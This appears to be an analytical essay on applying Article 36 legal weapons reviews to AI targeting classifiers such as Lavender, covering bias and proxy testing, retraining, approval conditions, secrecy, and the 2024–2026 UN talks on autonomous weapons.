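When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, Article 36 requires the state to determine whether its use would, "in some or all circumstances", violate the protocol or any other international law that binds the state. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) explains that the review covers normal or expected use, not every possible misuse.

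Lawyers dispute whether the ban on adverse distinction covers targeting. Even a reviewer who thinks it doesn't still has to consider discrimination, because human rights law also prohibits it. Buchan counts human rights law among the rules a reviewer must apply, although its relationship with IHL is contested.

More than 170 states are party to the protocol, but fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons, according to a 2019 count that Buchan cites. Others may do so in secret, since Article 36 does not require a standing committee and a single official can carry out a review. Buchan still thinks many parties probably do not comply.

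The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but both review new weapons. The US does so as policy and has expressly denied that Article 36 reflects customary law. Israel has called reviews the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful means of warfare, but has not accepted that customary law requires them. Since neither country reviews weapons out of a sense of legal obligation, their practice does little to establish a customary duty to do so.

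The ICRC derives a duty to review weapons from common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to respect IHL and ensure respect for it. This duty would also bind the US and Israel. Buchan accepts the argument but considers the duty narrower than the one in Article 36, because it requires a review only before a weapon enters service and only for compliance with IHL. For a classifier, that review would come after the developer had chosen the labels and features.

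### When a decision support system needs a review

An autonomous weapon needs a review. A decision support system does not attack anyone, so it needs one only if it counts as part of a weapon or as a "means" of warfare. Buchan uses a common definition of "means" that covers equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Commentators Buchan cites apply this definition to any surveillance system that collects and processes information used in targeting. Software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate would not qualify.

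On this reading, Lavender is a means of warfare even though humans make the final decision. Two related Israeli systems also qualify: Gospel, which identifies buildings and other structures as targets, and Where's Daddy?, which tracks people to their homes. Lavender would still qualify if analysts use it to identify targets, even though the Israeli military describes it as a database.

The definition may be too broad, because armies use almost any intelligence archive in targeting. A reviewer with limited time could reasonably start with software that scores or labels people, since officers may accept its output instead of forming their own judgement.

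American policy is narrower because it requires reviews only of weapons and weapon systems. A 1979 US Army regulation limits a weapon system to components that directly injure or damage. A classifier that ranks suspects for analysts could therefore avoid an American review, but a party to the protocol would have to review it if Buchan is right.

Once a state decides that surveillance software developed for law enforcement would be useful in war, Article 36 also requires the state to review the software for that use.

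### When retraining makes a system new

Article 36 covers only "new" weapons, means and methods. Buchan argues that an existing system becomes new when it undergoes a material change. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count, but converting software that defends a state's own network into software that attacks an enemy's would. Buchan therefore rejects the view that AI systems need continuous review. Australia's 2024 guide to weapons reviews, by contrast, extends the review of autonomous weapons from inception through their time in service. The legal scholars Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders also favour review throughout a system's life.

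A "material change" standard is hard to apply to retraining, because nobody knows how much the classifier has changed until somebody tests it. Retraining could leave precision at 90 percent while shifting the classifier's reliance from second-hand phones to prayer attendance. A workable compromise would be to repeat the same tests after every retraining and require a new legal review if any result falls outside the reviewer's limits. Lowering the classification threshold should also count as a material change, because it exposes more people to attack.

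Supporters of lifelong review have a stronger argument when the population changes but the system does not. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.2 percent of settled civilians and 2 percent of displaced civilians, whose movements look more suspicious. If 5 percent of civilians are displaced, the overall false positive rate is 0.29 percent. If fighting raises that share to 40 percent, the rate more than triples to 0.92 percent. A test based only on changes to the system would not trigger a review.

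A reviewer who accepts Buchan's view can still deal with this by limiting the approval to a stated population. For example, if the highest acceptable rate is 0.5 percent, the approval could lapse once more than a sixth of civilians are displaced. This achieves much of what lifelong review would, provided that somebody tracks displacement.

### The argument a developer would have to make

A developer who wants approval has to show that, in the intended place and use, the classifier does not expose anyone to attack because of a prohibited attribute. The argument needs five premises:

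1. A legal authority has fixed the forbidden attributes and the permitted indicators.
2. The people in the tests resemble the people the classifier will score.
3. The output does not depend directly on a forbidden attribute.
4. The evaluator has found the remaining proxy use, and the legal authority considers it justified.
5. The model in the field is the one the evaluator tested.

**Attributes and indicators.** No technical method can produce the list of forbidden attributes and permitted indicators. The evidence for this list would be a dated document, signed before testing began, that names each forbidden attribute and the features that count as part of it, such as prayer attendance for religion. The document should also set the thresholds for proxy use and explain how each permitted indicator relates to hostile conduct or to a function in the armed group. The people who write it can still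 overlook a proxy such as the prepaid phone.

An evaluator can check whether the test records resemble those from the intended area of use by training a small model to tell them apart. If the model does no better than guessing, the two sets look alike on the recorded features. If it has an AUC of 0.9, they differ considerably, and the evaluator can examine which features the model used to distinguish them.

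Similar records may still mean different things in different districts. Frequent night calls might come from fighters in one and from market traders in another. The evaluator would need to know who the fighters are in the new district to detect this, and an army seldom knows that. Before a war begins, it may have no records from the area. The premise is therefore especially hard to support for a weapon intended for future conflicts.

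Evidence about direct dependence is the strongest, at least for tabular data. A developer can delete the attribute from the inputs, and a reviewer can inspect them to confirm this. If the attribute has to stay, a formal proof can cover every possible record for a small network. For a larger one, the operator can run each real record twice, changing the attribute the second time, and withhold any flag that changes. This takes little computation and doesn't rely on a sample. There is no exact equivalent for photographs.

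Several methods can find proxies for prohibited attributes, but they miss different things. Counterfactual tests can reveal a feature's effect only if the evaluator thinks to change that feature. Probes and interventions can find an attribute that a network has inferred from an image. Comparing error rates may reveal harm whose cause nobody suspected. Feature attribution can suggest where to look, but it is too unreliable to show that the classifier does not rely on a feature.

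A reviewer can ask how well these methods find planted proxies. Suppose three methods miss 30, 40 and 50 percent of them. If the misses were unrelated, all three together would miss 6 percent. But if every proxy that the best method misses is also too subtle for the others, they would still miss 30 percent. The evaluator should try all the methods on the same planted proxies and report the percentage that all of them miss.

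Even a perfect search would leave the question of justification, which the legal authority has to answer for each proxy.

An inspector can check that the deployed model is the one that was tested by comparing their digital fingerprints, short codes calculated from a file. If anyone alters the model, its fingerprint will no longer match that of the tested version. The fingerprint should also cover the threshold and the software that prepares the records. Outsiders who aren't allowed to see the model could rely on a zero-knowledge proof instead, but neither method checks whether the records are true.

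The argument can be no stronger than its weakest premise. Suppose a reviewer is 99 percent confident in each of the premises about direct dependence and the deployed model, 95 percent in the one about the list of attributes and indicators, 80 percent in the one about the test population, and 70 percent in the one about proxy use. The chance that all five premises hold is at most 70 percent, and it could be as low as 43 percent if no two premises are ever false together. Proving that there is no direct dependence would raise this lower figure by only one point, so a developer should put further effort into proxies and the test population.

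### Test success as luck

Buchan observes that a system may distinguish combatants from civilians very well in tests even though nobody can explain how. Without a sound technical explanation, its compliance with the law "may be more luck than judgement".

If a classifier makes only two errors in a random sample of 2,000 cases, its success is not statistical luck, but it may depend on a coincidence in the test data. Suppose all the fighters in the test footage were standing near pickup trucks and none of the civilians were. A network that had learned only to recognise trucks would score perfectly, but it would misidentify farmers as fighters in a district where farmers drive trucks.

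A targeting classifier's errors are harder to observe than a drug's effects, and an enemy may deliberately change the conditions. Buchan notes that attackers can alter an object's appearance so that a system mistakes a school bus for a military vehicle. This weakens the reply a developer could make, that people often rely on things they cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, which was reasonable because they could observe its effects on patients like those they were treating.

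A reviewer does not always need a complete explanation of how the classifier works, but should ask for more than a high test score. The evaluator can list coincidences that might explain the classifier's success, such as fighters appearing near trucks, and test it on cases that break the pattern, such as fighters away from trucks and civilians beside trucks. If the classifier still succeeds, those coincidences become a less plausible explanation. If the evaluator cannot obtain such cases, the reviewer could limit the classifier's use to conditions that closely match the tests.

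### Why human targeters face no such test

Armies let intelligence officers select targets without examining their brains for a representation of religion. It may therefore seem unfair to demand this much evidence about a classifier, especially if the officers are more biased.

Article 36 covers weapons, means and methods of warfare, not people, which partly explains the difference. IHL gives people duties and holds them responsible. A commander can question an officer who picks targets by religion, and a court can punish that officer, but they cannot question or punish a classifier. This argument is weaker if commanders and courts rarely act.

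A better reason is scale. Suppose 100 officers each assess 370 of 37,000 files, and ten of the officers are prejudiced against a minority. Their prejudice could affect 3,700 files. If one classifier with the same prejudice scores everyone, its prejudice could affect all 37,000.

A classifier is also easier to test than an officer. An evaluator can submit the same file to a classifier twice, changing only the religion, and the first submission will not affect the second result. An officer might remember the first version, so the evaluator would have to give the two versions to different officers and compare averages, as researchers did when they sent employers fictitious résumés. Because a mistake could kill someone, it is reasonable to demand evidence that a developer can obtain so easily.

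The objection does show that a reviewer should compare the classifier with the process it would replace. If changing a person's religion altered 6 percent of officers' decisions but only 1 percent of the classifier's, rejecting the classifier could leave the minority worse off. But the officers' prejudice would not make the classifier lawful. The reviewer could require the developer to remove the remaining dependence, which is usually easier than removing prejudice from an officer. The army would also have learned from the comparison that its officers need closer supervision.

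### Approval, conditions or refusal

Because Article 36 covers use in "some or all circumstances", a reviewer can approve a system for some uses and prohibit others. Buchan gives the example of an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately otherwise. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist so that they deploy the vehicle only in suitable conditions.

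A reviewer could approve a classifier without special conditions if the evidence supported all five premises across its whole expected use. This might be possible for a system that recognises a particular type of tank, provided testing covered the places and weather in which the army would use it. It is much less likely for a system that infers membership of an armed group from phone records.

Attaching conditions to an approval makes sense when it is clear what the evidence does not cover. The reviewer could restrict the classifier to one district, forbid any threshold below 80, require the developer to remove the prepaid-phone feature, and suspend use when displacement exceeds a sixth. If it remained uncertain whether the classifier relied on proxies, the reviewer could also forbid a strike unless an analyst had evidence of hostile conduct that did not come from the classifier. Requiring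 a human to approve each flag would do little if that person spent only 20 seconds on it, as officers reportedly did with Lavender.

Conditions on a weapon's approval work only if people follow them. Buchan would require commanders who use Where's Daddy? to assess the danger to civilians carefully before each attack and to consider waiting or using a smaller weapon. But the system's purpose is to find people at home, where their families may be, so commanders would have to resist using it for the purpose the army acquired it for. A reviewer who doubts that they will comply should prefer a technical restriction, such as software that prevents users from lowering the threshold, or refuse approval.

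Reviewers should also refuse approval if the classifier relies on religion to mark people as targets and the developer cannot correct this, or if the evidence is too weak for any conditions to make the use lawful. Buchan places the burden on technical experts to satisfy reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may have to impose strict conditions or conclude that the army cannot deploy the system. A developer should therefore not win approval merely because nobody has found a proxy for a prohibited attribute.

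SIPRI concludes that bias in military AI cannot be removed entirely, but that testing, limits on use and requirements to verify targets can reduce its consequences. A reviewer therefore need not demand a system free of all bias, but should record how much bias the tests could have missed.

### Secrecy and the supplier's data

States usually conduct weapons reviews in secret and classify the results. Buchan considers the security concerns legitimate but notes that secrecy makes reviews inconsistent and leads outsiders to doubt whether states conduct them rigorously, or at all.

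A state could publish a good deal about its review without helping an enemy. It could disclose the list of forbidden attributes, the size of the test and how often changing a person's recorded religion changed whether they were flagged, without revealing which phone habits raise a person's score. It could also name the body that conducted the review and confirm that it was independent of the developer. Australia has published its review guide, and France has proposed that states exchange information about their procedures and jointly define best practices. Sharing procedures would make it easier to recognise a state whose procedures could never detect bias, though it would not verify any particular system.

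Secrecy can also keep evidence from the reviewer. A supplier may treat its training data as a trade secret, and an intelligence agency may refuse to reveal why it labelled someone a fighter. Buchan stresses that a state buying a weapon must conduct its own review and cannot simply rely on the manufacturer's assurances or another state's review. Similarly, the court in *Bridges* found that a supplier's confidentiality did not excuse the police from their own duty to check for bias.

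Without the training data, a reviewer can test a model's outputs but cannot check the labels it was trained on. Even limited access would help. If 5 percent of the people labelled as fighters were civil defence workers, a random sample of 60 people with that label would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. A reviewer with security clearance could examine those 60 files on the supplier's or agency's premises without copying anything. This would work only if the files contained enough information to recognise a civil defence worker, and if the reviewer rather than the supplier drew the sample.

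A state has the most power to secure such access before it signs the contract, when it can still buy another system if the supplier refuses. A notice for a SIPRI event listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes procurement as the phase in which states specify how humans will interact with a system, conduct legal reviews and carry out assurance. SIPRI recommends that states develop the expertise to consider bias at this stage. A contract could require the supplier to provide the full model and a sample of its labels, and to notify the state of every retraining.

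### British, American and Australian rules

The UK, the US and Australia all conduct weapons reviews and have made general commitments on bias. They differ more in what they review, and when, than in how their policies address bias.

| | Approach to reviews | Commitment on bias |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Reviews again after any change in a system's use or capability; reviews equipment even if another state already uses it | A 2022 defence policy requires those responsible for AI systems to mitigate unintended bias proactively |
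| US | Reviews weapons and weapon systems, as policy | Defence principles adopted in 2020 call for deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias |
| Australia | Extends review of autonomous weapons across their life; can attach conditions on use | Endorsed a 2023 declaration calling for proactive steps to minimise unintended bias |

The UK and the US also endorsed the 2023 declaration, which is not legally binding. The word "unintended" suits engineers, most of whom are not trying to discriminate. It is less suitable as a legal limit, because a limit on unintended bias would not cover an officer who deliberately chose a religious indicator.

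None of these commitments sets a maximum error rate or requires a particular test, and they may not form part of the legal review. Buchan argues that Article 36 requires an assessment against the law, not against ethical principles for the responsible use of military AI. On this reading, a reviewer would have to consider bias only where it could lead to a breach of international law. That still covers a good deal, because such breaches include failures to take feasible precautions. But a developer could satisfy a general bias policy without giving the reviewer the evidence needed to judge whether the classifier is lawful.

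### Bias in the UN weapons talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. The UN's disarmament research institute traces the discussion of racial and gender bias in these talks to 2019 (UNIDIR, 2024). Gender bias remained on the agenda in 2022 and 2023 but did not appear in the final documents.

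In March 2024, Canada, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico and Panama submitted the working paper *Addressing Bias in Autonomous Weapons*, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. SIPRI (2024) also lists Austria, Belgium and Uruguay as sponsors, while Cho (2024), in *What Works to Tackle Biases in Artificial Intelligence?*, counts ten states. The sponsors worried that data-based systems would reproduce existing inequalities.

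Bode (2024) described that session as the group's most substantive discussion of bias so far. She argued that bias is as much a social problem as a technical one, so technical solutions alone cannot address it. Her point applies to weapons reviews, because no test can determine whether using a proxy is justified.

By December 2025, the draft in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) included a provision that states should take measures to prevent and mitigate unintended bias "as much as possible", including bias in datasets. It also called for legal reviews, realistic simulations and a further review after any modification that significantly affects how a system identifies, selects or engages targets. The draft covered only systems that do all three without human intervention, so it would not cover a decision support system like Lavender.

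States debated a later version of these clauses at the group's final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records Ukraine arguing that states *must* mitigate bias because doing so is part of the duty of precaution. Peru wanted "to the extent feasible" in place of "as much as possible". Mexico said that, because of possible algorithmic bias, tests should reflect the unpredictability of real combat. The UK proposed requiring simulations only when necessary and a new review only after changes with a "material" impact, a term it considered more familiar to reviewers.

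Ukraine's argument would make the duty firmer but would leave open how much testing is enough. The British proposal on simulations is reasonable for a system that an army can test adequately in other ways. If nobody can yet collect data in the place where a classifier is meant to be used, a simulation may be the only available test, but it will reproduce its designers' assumptions about the people living there.

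The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records Austria's later complaint that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats got a requirement for "predictable and reliable" operation deleted during the last 15 hours of negotiations. If so, reviewers lost wording they could have cited when a developer could not explain how a system would behave in a new place.

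Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the convention's Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Such a mandate required consensus. Among the opponents, the US preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing IHL already governs these weapons. A civil society coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

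States gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. They will not decide whether it should be binding until the drafting is complete.
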